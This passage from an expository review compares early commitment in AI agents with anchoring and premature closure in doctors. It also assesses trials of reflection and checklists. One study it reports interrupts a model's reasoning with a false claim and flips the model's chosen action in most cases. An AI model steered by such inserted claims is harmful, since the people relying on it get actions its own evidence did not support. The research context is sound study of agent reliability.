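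Akke and colleagues found similar habits in their chemistry experiments, even though the models' beliefs generally changed too much in response to new data. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 consistently avoided the best of the available ligands, which are molecules that attach to a metal catalyst. They did so with and without reasoning, and with and without a statistical tool.

### How early an agent settles

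Another approach is to measure when an agent settles on a course, whether or not the course is right. Mehta and Datta looked for this in the internal activity of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and found a link between that activity and run length. But the overlap between the texts that repeated runs had retrieved predicted run length much better (a correlation of −0.63), and the link was no longer significant after they adjusted for that overlap. On the harder half of the questions, there was no link even before the adjustment.

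They also tried to make the agent settle early by adding an instruction at the third step to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. For comparison, other runs received a neutral text of the same length or no extra text.

| Text added at the third step | Relative variation in run length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

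Run lengths varied 28% less with the instruction than with the neutral text. The difference from runs with no added text was smaller and could be due to chance. Accuracy hardly differed, so early commitment did no visible harm here. But the test was mild, because the agent got most of the questions right anyway and nothing in the later steps was designed to contradict its chosen strategy. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction in practice because it could reinforce a wrong interpretation.

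Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, closely followed individual decisions. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a grid, pick up a key and unlock a door. As the model reasoned about each move, the researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and forced it to choose a direction. Its choice changed an average of six times per move before settling, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the model stated its choice in words, it nearly always did so after the choice had settled, by a median of 523 tokens.

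About half of the reasoning came after the choice had stopped changing. This doesn't show that the choice was premature, since every decision stops changing at some point and the remaining text may be a useful check. The model answered questions about its surroundings about equally well before that point (82.8% correct) and after it (83.0%), so it did not settle on its choice by correcting a mistake about the grid. In three cases the researchers describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

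The model's preferred action was also easy to overturn. Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning and inserted a claim that its second choice was correct. If the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, it switched every time. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases, whereas a neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases overall. In another test, they combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from a different one. The model then gave a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that this reasoning had originally led to, and about 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid.

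These results suggest that reasoning written about one situation can steer a model's action in another. The shop agent's old notes could influence it in the same way, and so could one sentence that contradicts them. But the model in the grid made each decision from a clean context, with no record of its earlier moves, so the experiment can't show whether a preference grows stronger over a run.

### Longer runs and later steps

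In the hidden-fault study, agents that experimented for longer did not diagnose better. Gogleva and colleagues split each model's sessions at that model's median number of experiments. Accuracy was 0.26 in sessions above the median and 0.29 in those below it. The extra evidence should have helped, so something may have held the agents back as their sessions went on. However, the agents chose when to stop, and they may have experimented longest on the organisms they found hardest. The sessions were also short, with at most 31 experiments, and the records in the replay tests were only 1,000 to 1,500 tokens long.

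Ríos-García and colleagues came closer to a controlled test of how an agent's success depends on how far a wrong run has gone. They replayed either the opening steps of a failed run or nearly all of it, then let an agent continue as though the steps were its own. They used tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. When the replay left out only the last one or two steps, success fell to 12% or less in two domains that required hypotheses: identifying ions and working out molecular structures. Success stayed at 40% or more in predicting the properties of materials, a procedural task.

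The researchers interpret this as strong anchoring by wrong reasoning. The result fits that interpretation, but a nearly complete failed run passes on more than its reasoning. It may lack the one test that would have settled the question. The software also carried out the replayed actions again, which in the ion task would have used up part of a limited sample. Replaying the same actions and results without the agent's comments would separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the situation the run left behind.

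The way their software shortened text could favour early conclusions in longer runs. The agents could make between 20 and 40 calls to the model. If the text outgrew the context window, the software cut each old tool result to 100 characters but left the agent's own messages intact. The agent could then see its conclusions in full but only fragments of the evidence for them.

Agents do change their estimates during a run, sometimes for the worse. In *BAGEN* (2026), agents judged at successive turns whether a task was feasible. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Gemini scored 21.9 points higher on its judgements from all turns than on those from the first turn alone. On SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, Qwen scored 12.5 points lower on all turns than on the first, so its estimates became less accurate as the work went on. This is a different failure from keeping an early estimate,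 but it could do as much damage in a long run.

Fei and colleagues collected 92-step runs, the longest that researchers searched systematically for ignored evidence. But they counted failures per run and did not compare early steps with late ones. Every run also ended with a written report and a review, so an agent may have kept a flawed conclusion because it was finishing the last task on its list, however long the run was.

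Developers who run agents for much longer often limit the history the agents see, which makes the effect of length harder to observe. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon. The agent's actions stayed in its context for 100 turns, after which the software replaced them with a summary. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context, criticized the agent's play and tried to point out hallucinations. If such an agent drops a wrong plan, the cause could be the critic, the removal of old actions from the context or the agent itself. A wrong plan may also persist because the critic read the same misleading history and missed the error.

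The Pokémon agent also kept its summaries in its context, so a wrong guess in a summary could stay there word for word long after the software had removed the actions that led to it. In the OpenClaw runs that Min and Chen studied, by contrast, most unsupported entries disappeared when the agent wrote its next summary.

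## How doctors hold to an early diagnosis

An agent leaves a transcript of its run, but doctors usually leave little record of their reasoning. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), an article in favour of teaching doctors about bias, notes that doctors reason quickly, rarely write down the steps and may not be aware of them. Medical researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They reconstruct cases that went wrong, look at which tests doctors ordered, or give doctors written cases and vary the order of the findings.

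Emergency doctors form about a quarter of their diagnostic hypotheses before they meet the patient, and most of the rest within five minutes. These early hypotheses are often right. When family doctors knew only the patient's main complaint, they named the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases. Keeping a first diagnosis is therefore often sensible, so evidence of error has to show that doctors keep it when later findings should have changed their minds.

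### Reviews of cases that went wrong

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) provides the best-known evidence on premature closure. The researchers collected 100 errors from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the patients were injured, and 33 of them died. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that had contributed to each error. They judged seven cases to be nobody's fault and found 548 contributing factors in the other 93, almost six per case.

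Cognitive factors played a part in 74 cases and system-related factors, such as poor communication, in 65. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports that 28 cases had only cognitive factors and 19 had only system-related ones, which leaves 46 with both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and faulty knowledge was uncommon.

Every case in this collection ended in error, so the collection can't show how often doctors stop early and turn out to be right. The simulated emergencies run by Prakash and colleagues give some idea. Raters saw premature closure in 55 of 70 sessions, yet the junior doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57, so at least 42 sessions had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis. Doctors who anchored did take longer to reach the diagnosis. But because premature closure was so common, a reviewer who read only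 the failures would have found it in many of them even if it were unrelated to the outcome.

*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* starts from patients instead of known errors. Two clinicians read the records of 347 patients at five Swiss hospitals, in random order, and found a diagnostic error in 52 of them (15%). In 40 of these cases, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. This could be because of premature closure or because they didn't know that the disease can present in that way, and the records don't show which.

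Asking the doctors themselves has other drawbacks. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022) asked 130 doctors to describe their most memorable error and say which of ten biases had contributed. Sixty per cent chose anchoring and 58.5% chose premature closure. But the questionnaire supplied and explained the terms, and the errors that doctors remember best are probably not typical. Doctors in their first two years of training mostly blamed a lack of knowledge and experience.

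### What a triage note changes

In the invented case of the breathless woman, a triage note about asthma led the doctor away from a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) looked for this effect in the records of 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018. All the patients were short of breath and had previously been diagnosed with heart failure. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and 4.1% of these entries mentioned heart failure.

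Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor with and without the mention. They adjusted for age, earlier blood clots, cancer, recent surgery, a fast pulse and other differences between the patients.

| Outcome | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 min | 74.9 min | +15.5 min (5.7 to 25.3) |
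| Blood test used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

The last row matters most for the interpretation. If nurses had mentioned heart failure mainly when a clot was unlikely, fewer clots should have been found over the next 30 days in the patients with a mention, and there was no sign of this. The interval is wide enough to include a rate about a fifth lower, but testing fell by a third, so even that difference would probably not justify the whole drop.

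The evidence that doctors diagnosed patients later is weaker than the evidence on testing, because it rests on few diagnoses. The entry mentioned heart failure for about 4,400 visits. Before adjustment, doctors diagnosed an embolism in the emergency department in 0.05% of these visits, or about two. At the other group's rate, they would have diagnosed one in about eleven visits.

The doctors may also have been responding to something other than the nurse's entry. A patient who tells the nurse that the heart failure is back will probably tell the doctor the same thing. The nurse may know the patient from earlier visits, and the records don't include signs such as swelling in both legs, which would point to the heart. Ly and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and think anchoring contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other factors. Ly and Song (2023) later agreed in an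 exchange with critics, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, that the early research on anchoring concerned numbers and that controlled experiments would be useful.

Even if the entry did cause the difference, the doctors had not written it. They were in the same position as the shop agent when it receives a bug report already titled "rounding error". The difference is therefore weak evidence of how firmly people hold to their own conclusions.

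### Reading new findings to fit the diagnosis

Experiments with written cases address that question more directly, because the doctors form the early opinion themselves. In *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, Keenan, Kostopoulou and others (2012) gave 102 family doctors three cases with two possible diagnoses each. In one case, a patient's chest pain could come from the heart or from muscles and bones. The first three findings pointed strongly to one diagnosis. The next ones were neutral, and the doctors rated which diagnosis each finding favoured and how likely the two diagnoses now seemed.

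Another 36 doctors rated the same findings in random order, each as if it belonged to a different patient, so they had no leading diagnosis. Information distortion is the difference between the two groups' ratings, counted as positive when it favours the leading diagnosis. It averaged 1.78 points on a 21-point scale among doctors with up to ten years in practice and 1.04 among more experienced ones. It also rose by about 0.3 points for each extra point of belief in the leading diagnosis.

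Neutral findings should leave the odds of a diagnosis unchanged, but these doctors treated them as mild support for what they already believed, especially when they believed it strongly. In principle, a long series of uninformative results could make doctors more confident in an early diagnosis, but the cases were too short to show whether this happens.

In the last case, three further findings contradicted the first diagnosis. Half of the doctors read those three findings first instead, so both groups read the same facts in a different order. The evidence as a whole was balanced. Of the doctors who had initially leaned towards the first diagnosis, 56% kept it, only slightly more than the roughly half expected if order had made no difference.

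In two later experiments, 181 family doctors worked through the same cases. At the end, 98 preferred the diagnosis favoured by the last findings, 62 preferred the one favoured by the first, and 21 were undecided. These doctors also distorted what they read, mainly by underrating the support for the rival diagnosis, but the later evidence still had more influence. They rated the two diagnoses on separate scales. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) suggest that such scales may alter the distortion they are meant to measure.

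Doctors can settle on one explanation too readily even when nobody steers them towards it. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney gave 84 family doctors a case in which some features suggested a heart problem and others a musculoskeletal one. The doctors should have considered a heart problem because it could kill the patient, but 47 of them gave only the musculoskeletal diagnosis.

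Earlier information can also affect how doctors read images and recordings. Radiologists who had found one artificial nodule in a picture of the lungs sometimes missed a second one. In an experiment on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, participants read two cases with similar patients but different diagnoses, and the resemblance substantially lowered their accuracy. General practitioners commonly suggest a diagnosis in referral letters, and Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, cite evidence that wrong suggestions can lead to errors. In all such experiments, researchers choose material that will mislead, so the results show that doctors can be misled but not how often this happens on a ward.

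### Whether bias shortens or lengthens deliberation

Al Essa and colleagues timed 58 medical students to find out whether a misleading detail makes people settle on a diagnosis early, and so spend less time on a case, or weigh two hypotheses, and so spend more. Each student read four cases without such a detail, four with it at the start and four with it at the end. One of the 12 cases was a lawyer with abdominal pain who had cirrhosis of the liver and had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier. A diagnosis of "recurrent prostate cancer" counted as an error caused by the misleading detail.

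| Misleading detail | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Rate of errors that match the detail | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| At the start | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The students never slowed down, which is evidence against the idea of competing hypotheses. But faster reading can't explain all of the errors, because a detail at the end produced almost as many matching errors without a statistically significant change in reading time. The difference in accuracy between early and late details was not statistically significant either. The experiment therefore shows that a striking but irrelevant detail misleads students, but not whether it misleads them more when it comes first. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes a similar experiment in which such details also lowered the accuracy of qualified doctors in training.

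The students scored 0.27 even without any misleading detail. They were in their preclinical years and could not diagnose most of these patients, so it is hard to say whether the detail overrode what they knew or filled a gap in their knowledge.

### Bias or missing knowledge

That uncertainty is at the centre of a long dispute. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* (Croskerry and Campbell, 2021) presents one side, that doctors usually know enough but bias keeps them from using what they know. Croskerry and Campbell examined 30 misdiagnoses from two emergency departments and discussed each in detail with the doctor involved. They counted 168 instances of bias, or five to six per case, but found definite gaps in knowledge in only five cases. In one of these, a junior doctor didn't know that a normal chest X-ray doesn't rule out a pulmonary embolism.

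Anchoring was the most frequent bias, with 16 instances, and tended to be the first or second bias to occur in a case. Premature closure usually came around fourth and confirmation bias around fifth. This order fits the idea that a first impression leads to the later errors.

Croskerry and Campbell did not hold knowledge gaps and bias to the same standard. They counted a knowledge gap only when it was unmistakable, but they describe every bias as "probable", because a bias leaves no tangible proof. The department heads who reviewed the cases also taught clinical decision-making. In their defence, Croskerry and Campbell argue that experiments with written cases remove the fatigue, interruptions and uncertainty of real work, and so may miss the conditions in which bias does most harm.

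Others, including Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, emphasise the role of knowledge. In their account, a doctor's quick first ideas draw mostly on experience, and the slower analysis draws mostly on formal knowledge. Correct diagnoses tend to take less time than wrong ones, the opposite of what we would expect if hasty intuition caused most errors. That could simply be because hard cases take longer, but in several experiments, telling participants to hurry or to be thorough also made no difference to their accuracy. Severe time pressure did increase errors among novices.

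The two explanations may be parts of the same one. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* describes an experiment in which 62 doctors encountered certain diagnoses in a first phase, then saw similar-looking cases of other diseases. The researchers split the doctors into two equal groups by how well they knew the features that distinguish the look-alike diseases. The groups had about the same clinical experience. The less knowledgeable doctors wrongly repeated the earlier diagnosis more often, but only in cases the first phase was designed to bias. Across all 62 doctors, the attempt to bias them had no significant effect.

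The bias thus mainly affected doctors who could not tell the two diseases apart. Researchers cannot randomly assign doctors a level of knowledge, so another trait that goes with knowledge could explain the result. Still, Gogleva and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents, which gave up wrong hypotheses far more reliably when the prompt stated what each hypothesis predicted.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as knowledge. Suppose the doctor treating the breathless woman knows what a pulmonary embolism is but not that it can cause a wheeze. A reviewer could reasonably call this anchoring on the triage note, premature closure or a gap in knowledge. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, a study of malpractice claims, allowed several causes per error. It found failures of judgement in 79% of 181 errors and failures of knowledge in 48%, far more than Graber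 and colleagues or Croskerry and Campbell reported. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* gave each misdiagnosis only one label, but its discussion acknowledges that a lack of diagnostic skill may explain some premature closure.

### Knowing how the case ended

Reviewers also tend to find more bias when they know that the diagnosis was wrong. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) gave 37 doctors eight deliberately ambiguous cases and a list of biases to look for. The doctors belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they were unusually familiar with the subject. The ending implied that the diagnosis had been right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half.

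The doctors reported 1.75 biases per case when the case ended well and 3.45 when it ended badly. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by an outcome nobody could have known at the time. The doctors also failed to agree on which biases were present. Agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Croskerry and Campbell reply that people also learn through hindsight, and that it need not distort judgment much if the reviewer is objective and well informed. Zwaan's participants were well informed, but hindsight still distorted their judgment. Better procedures may help more. The two raters in the study by Prakash and colleagues used a fixed questionnaire and discussed ten practice sessions, and they agreed well on every bias except overconfidence. Their agreement makes the labels repeatable, but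 raters trained the same way can make the same mistake.

Judging that a diagnosis was wrong often requires later information, so some hindsight is unavoidable. But that information is a poor guide to why the doctor made the diagnosis.

### Labelling failed agent runs

Anyone who labels the causes of failed agent runs faces the same problems. A reader who knows the fault was in discounts.py will probably see premature closure in the shop agent's first note about rounding, but the same note would look like quick, competent work if rounding had been the cause. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in agent records but read only failed runs, so they could not say how often successful runs contain the same pattern.

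Researchers can reduce this problem by mixing in successful runs and cutting each transcript before the final answer and score. They can also test human or model reviewers by giving some copies of a run a good ending and others a bad one, as Zwaan and colleagues did. High agreement between a judging model and human experts does not rule out the problem, because both may have known the outcome.

It also helps to record what the agent did separately from why. Two readers can check whether it opened discounts.py after seeing the log entry, but they are much less likely to agree on whether the agent was anchored.

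It is easier to test whether an agent erred for lack of knowledge than whether a doctor did. Researchers can ask a fresh copy of the model what total the log should show if the rounding were at fault. If the copy can't answer, the original agent probably misread the entry because it didn't know either. If the copy answers correctly, the agent's own notes become a more likely cause.

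## Trials of cognitive forcing, reflection and checklists

A reminder to reconsider may be enough for doctors who have the knowledge they need but were misled by a first impression. It won't help much if they don't know how two diseases differ, because they first need to be taught the difference. Researchers have tested both kinds of remedy, mostly by giving doctors or students written cases and counting the correct diagnoses.

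### Rules for considering alternatives

A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule or prompt that makes a person consider alternatives at a set point in a decision. Croskerry proposed the idea for emergency medicine in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), arguing that thinking errors cause most wrong diagnoses in that field and that doctors can learn to prevent them. Croskerry distinguished universal, generic and specific strategies, and The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* gives examples of the last two. A generic strategy is a question that fits any patient, such as which diagnosis the doctor must not miss. A specific strategy applies to one situation, such as an emergency team always ordering an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray and a blood test for heart damage when an adult with chest pain suddenly gets worse.

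Hartigan and colleagues explain that a doctor using a generic strategy has to know about common biases, notice one at work, decide to intervene and then apply a suitable remedy. A specific rule avoids most of these steps because the symptom triggers the rule. A rule to exclude a clot whenever a breathless patient has a swollen calf would have helped the woman with the asthma label, even if her doctor had never heard of anchoring.

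Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested training in these strategies on final-year medical students during a four-week emergency rotation. The 145 students in the first eight rotations attended a 90-minute seminar, while the 46 in the next three had that time for private study. The seminar covered search satisficing (stopping after finding one diagnosis and so missing a second), availability bias (favouring a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind), and how to counter both.

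More than three weeks later, the students took an exam that included six test cases. Two cases had a second diagnosis to find, and two had an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one. The other two each had only one diagnosis, to catch students who searched too eagerly.

| Result | Trained | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Found it, among those who searched | 54% | 48% |
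| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Both groups were at least as likely to add a second diagnosis when there was none as when there was one, so their main problem was probably misreading the X-rays and electrocardiograms rather than stopping too soon. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, and the researchers did not assign the students at random. Sherbino and colleagues also suggest that beginners may already reason slowly and deliberately. If so, a rule against hasty intuition would help them little, and experienced doctors might benefit more.

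*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a later trial that included qualified doctors and prompted participants while they worked. It used four prompts whose initials spell SLOW: is the doctor sure and why, what is lacking in the data, what if the opposite were true, and what is the worst case? Participants worked online through ten cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. Software randomly assigned each participant to answer the prompts after every case or to work without them.

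Participants given the prompts got 2.8 cases right on average, and those without them got 3.1. In the case about diagnostic momentum, four of 37 people were right with the prompts and three of 37 without. About three quarters of the 300 people who signed up gave incomplete or unusable answers, so the trial ended with fewer than half of the 168 participants it needed. Even so, the 95% interval for the difference, from 0.94 fewer correct cases with the prompts to 0.45 more, excludes the improvement of one case in ten that O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for. The result is less secure if the prompts caused some people to quit, because the two groups would not be comparable.

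The prompts did not noticeably slow people down either. The group given prompts took 1,472 seconds on average, compared with 1,359 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants may have clicked through the questions without much thought.

O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 other students and doctors to think aloud as they worked, most of them using the tool. Those who used it liked it, and the researchers judged that it made their thinking more careful and their plans for the patient safer. But participants rarely changed an answer they had given, and did so only slightly more often with the tool. The contrast with the trial suggests that a user's sense of having thought more carefully is poor evidence of better answers.

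Hartigan and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which teaching mental health professionals about cognitive errors and how to counter them reduced their mistakes on written cases of bipolar disorder in children. The training concerned a single diagnosis, so it may also have taught them about the disorder itself.

### Structured reflection

Structured reflection replaces the general instruction to reconsider with a written comparison. The version developed by Mamede, Schmidt and their colleagues begins with the doctor reading the case and writing down the most likely diagnosis. The doctor then lists the findings that support it, the findings that speak against it, and the findings that should be present if it were correct but are missing. The next step is to do the same for each alternative and rate how likely each diagnosis is. For the breathless woman, the result might look like this:

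| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Breathlessness, faint wheeze, childhood asthma | Swollen calf, which asthma doesn't explain | Clear relief from the inhaler |
| Pulmonary embolism | Breathlessness, swollen calf | Wheeze, which is not typical | Sharp pain on breathing in |

Breathlessness appears in both rows, so it does little to separate the diagnoses, while the calf finding supports only one. To fill in the last column, the doctor has to work out what each diagnosis predicts, which Gogleva and colleagues found so difficult for agents. But the procedure doesn't supply the answers, so a doctor who thinks a wheeze excludes a clot can fill in the whole table and still choose asthma.

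Mamede's group tested whether reflection counters availability bias in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). Thirty-six residents (doctors in specialist training), half in their first year and half in their second, first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled the earlier ones but had different diagnoses. Finally, they worked through those four again using structured reflection.

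The second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the cases that resembled earlier ones and 2.19 on the others, as availability bias would predict. The first-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 on the similar cases and 1.42 on the others. Reflection raised scores on the similar cases by 0.48 points, to 2.03, for the second-year residents and by 0.28 points, to 2.31, for the first-year residents.

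No group in this experiment simply reread the four cases, so the extra time could explain some or all of the improvement. In an editorial reported in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Pauker and Wong objected that the researchers had not treated that time as a drawback. They argued that doctors would have to use reflection selectively, and that nobody had shown how to recognize when a useful mental shortcut has become a bias.

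*Think Twice* compared several ways of reconsidering a diagnosis. Doctors diagnosed difficult cases, then reconsidered their diagnoses either without instructions or while looking for particular kinds of evidence. The table shows their accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Instruction on returning to the case | First diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Find evidence for the first diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 |
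| Find evidence against it | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Find both | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Accuracy across all four groups rose from 0.22 to 0.26. It rose most in the group told to look for supporting evidence and least in the group given no instructions, but the groups did not differ significantly, so the results do not show that the instructions mattered. The instruction to look for contrary evidence did not help most, as it should have if the doctors had been wrong mainly because they looked only for supporting evidence.

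Reflection did not improve diagnostic accuracy in a trial with 186 medical students. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave the students four fictional cases. One group wrote down only its first impression. The other two filled in a reflection table with space for either two or six alternatives.

| Group | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the table |
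|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The students who reflected were no more accurate than the others, and slightly less accurate than at the start. In roughly three cases out of ten, they had written down the correct diagnosis and then chosen another. Their main obstacle was telling which alternative fitted the patient best, rather than thinking of alternatives. Asking for six alternatives added little, since students given space for six wrote about three on average.

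### A second look without a structure

The simplest remedy is to ask people to review their conclusions. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (2015), Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues had 47 residents diagnose 16 cases quickly, then invited them to reconsider every answer and all the evidence. The residents decided which diagnoses to change. Half could reread the full case, while the others saw only the patient's main complaint and a photograph.

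The residents changed 60 of 745 diagnoses. Sixteen that had been wrong or only partly right became correct, and three that had been correct no longer were, so accuracy rose from 41.5% to 43.2%. The diagnoses they changed had been much less accurate than those they kept, so they had some sense of where they had gone wrong, but they left most of their errors unchanged. Residents who could reread the full case made more changes than the others without becoming more accurate.

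Monteiro and colleagues conclude that residents who knew enough had already found the right answer, and that the rest lacked the knowledge to find it by thinking longer. But the residents spent an average of only 97 seconds on a case the first time and 17 seconds the second time. If they were already satisfied with their answers, they may hardly have reconsidered them, which would be consistent with premature closure. The experiment can't distinguish residents who lacked the knowledge from those who had it but barely reconsidered their answers.

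### Learning the differences in advance

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues later designed an experiment that separates knowledge from the habit of reflecting (*‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, 2020). They recruited 91 second-year residents at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil. All the residents spent two hours on the same reflection exercise, in which they compared similar diseases, listed the features that distinguish them, and checked their lists against tables prepared by experts. The researchers randomly assigned some residents to study diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea and others to study diseases that cause jaundice, a yellowing of the skin.

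A week later, the residents read a case that had either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled one of these diseases and three the other, but all six had different diagnoses. A resident who had just read about hepatitis would therefore be at risk of seeing hepatitis in the three jaundice cases. Arranged by what the residents had studied, the accuracy scores were:

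| Cases | Had studied these diseases | Had studied the other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the case just read | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Not similar to it | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Residents who had studied the relevant diseases did equally well whether or not a misleading case came first. Those who had practised the same method on other diseases did clearly worse after a misleading case. They also gave the misleading diagnosis twice as often, in an average of 0.60 of the three similar cases, compared with 0.30. Since both groups had learned to reflect, the protection must have come from what they learned about the diseases. Practice at comparing diagnoses for diarrhoea did not carry over to jaundice, at least after one session.

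Mamede and colleagues tested the residents only a week after the training and only on written cases. The training prevented the extra errors caused by the misleading case but left many others, and even the best-prepared group had an accuracy score of only about 0.4.

### Checklists of questions and checklists of diagnoses

A checklist can supply knowledge at the moment of diagnosis, so the doctor doesn't have to remember it. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) proposed a general checklist to improve a doctor's thinking, a checklist of possible diagnoses, and a checklist of common pitfalls. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, separates process-focused checklists from content-specific ones. A process checklist, such as the SLOW prompts, contains questions like "what else can it be?". A content checklist for breathlessness would include pulmonary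 embolism.

Few experiments have directly compared lists of diagnoses with debiasing checklists. In one, summarized in AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists*, Shimizu and colleagues (2013) gave medical students a list of possible diagnoses, a general debiasing checklist or neither. The list of diagnoses improved accuracy, particularly on difficult cases, but the debiasing checklist had no significant effect. Hartigan and colleagues describe a similar result in electrocardiogram reading, where a tool for spotting cognitive biases did not reduce errors overall among residents and heart specialists in training.

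Earlier electrocardiogram studies by Sibbald and colleagues were more encouraging. *Diagnostic Reboot* (Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues, 2021) cites them as evidence that checklists help doctors at every level of experience find and fix mistakes, with the least experienced benefiting most. This is probably because a checklist makes them examine small details more carefully. Unlike a general question about bias, an electrocardiogram checklist directs attention to particular parts of the trace.

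A list of diagnoses can help a doctor by prompting more careful thought or by showing the right answer. An experiment by Kämmer and colleagues (2021) supports the second explanation, because the benefit depended on the correct diagnosis being on the list. Similarly, a list of likely faults would help the shop agent if it included the discount code, but a list of ten other files might only give the agent more places to look.

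Doctors at the University of Iowa tried content checklists on real patients in a small randomized trial. Seven doctors worked as usual with 47 patients, and seven used checklists with 53 patients. Each checklist was a card that listed possible diagnoses for one symptom, 22 on average, in order of how common they are. Symbols marked the diagnoses that doctors often miss and those that are dangerous to miss. After examining the patient, the doctor read the card aloud with the patient present. A month later, the researchers reviewed the medical records, telephoned patients if necessary, and counted an error if the diagnosis had changed in a way that would have altered treatment.

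The average error rate was 11.2% for doctors with checklists and 17.8% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the emergency department alone, the rates were 19.1% and 45.0%. That result is nominally significant, but it compares three doctors with two, and the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data. They estimate that an adequate trial would need 230 patients in each group.

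The researchers also recorded each diagnosis before and after the doctor read the card. Doctors considered 4.3 diagnoses on average before reading it and 6.5 after. But reading the card corrected the main diagnosis for only one of the 53 patients. The doctor had blamed that patient's swollen legs on kidney failure, then recognized that two medicines were responsible. One correction in 53 patients is about two percentage points, so reading the cards can't account for most of the gap between the groups. The doctors may have thought harder because they knew a checklist was coming, or the gap may be due to chance.

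The cards did no visible harm. Reading them took 80 seconds on average, no doctor gave up a correct diagnosis, and only one ordered an extra test. In another study, emergency doctors who used both general and symptom-specific checklists changed their working diagnosis in about 10% of cases. That figure doesn't show how many of the new diagnoses were better.

### Correct answers lost

Any remedy that makes people reconsider also gives them an opportunity to abandon a correct answer. The numbers of answers gained and lost vary considerably between trials:

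| Trial | Remedy | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Correct diagnoses lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monteiro and colleagues | Optional second look | 16 | 3 |
| Lambe and colleagues | Guided reflection | 30 | 40 |
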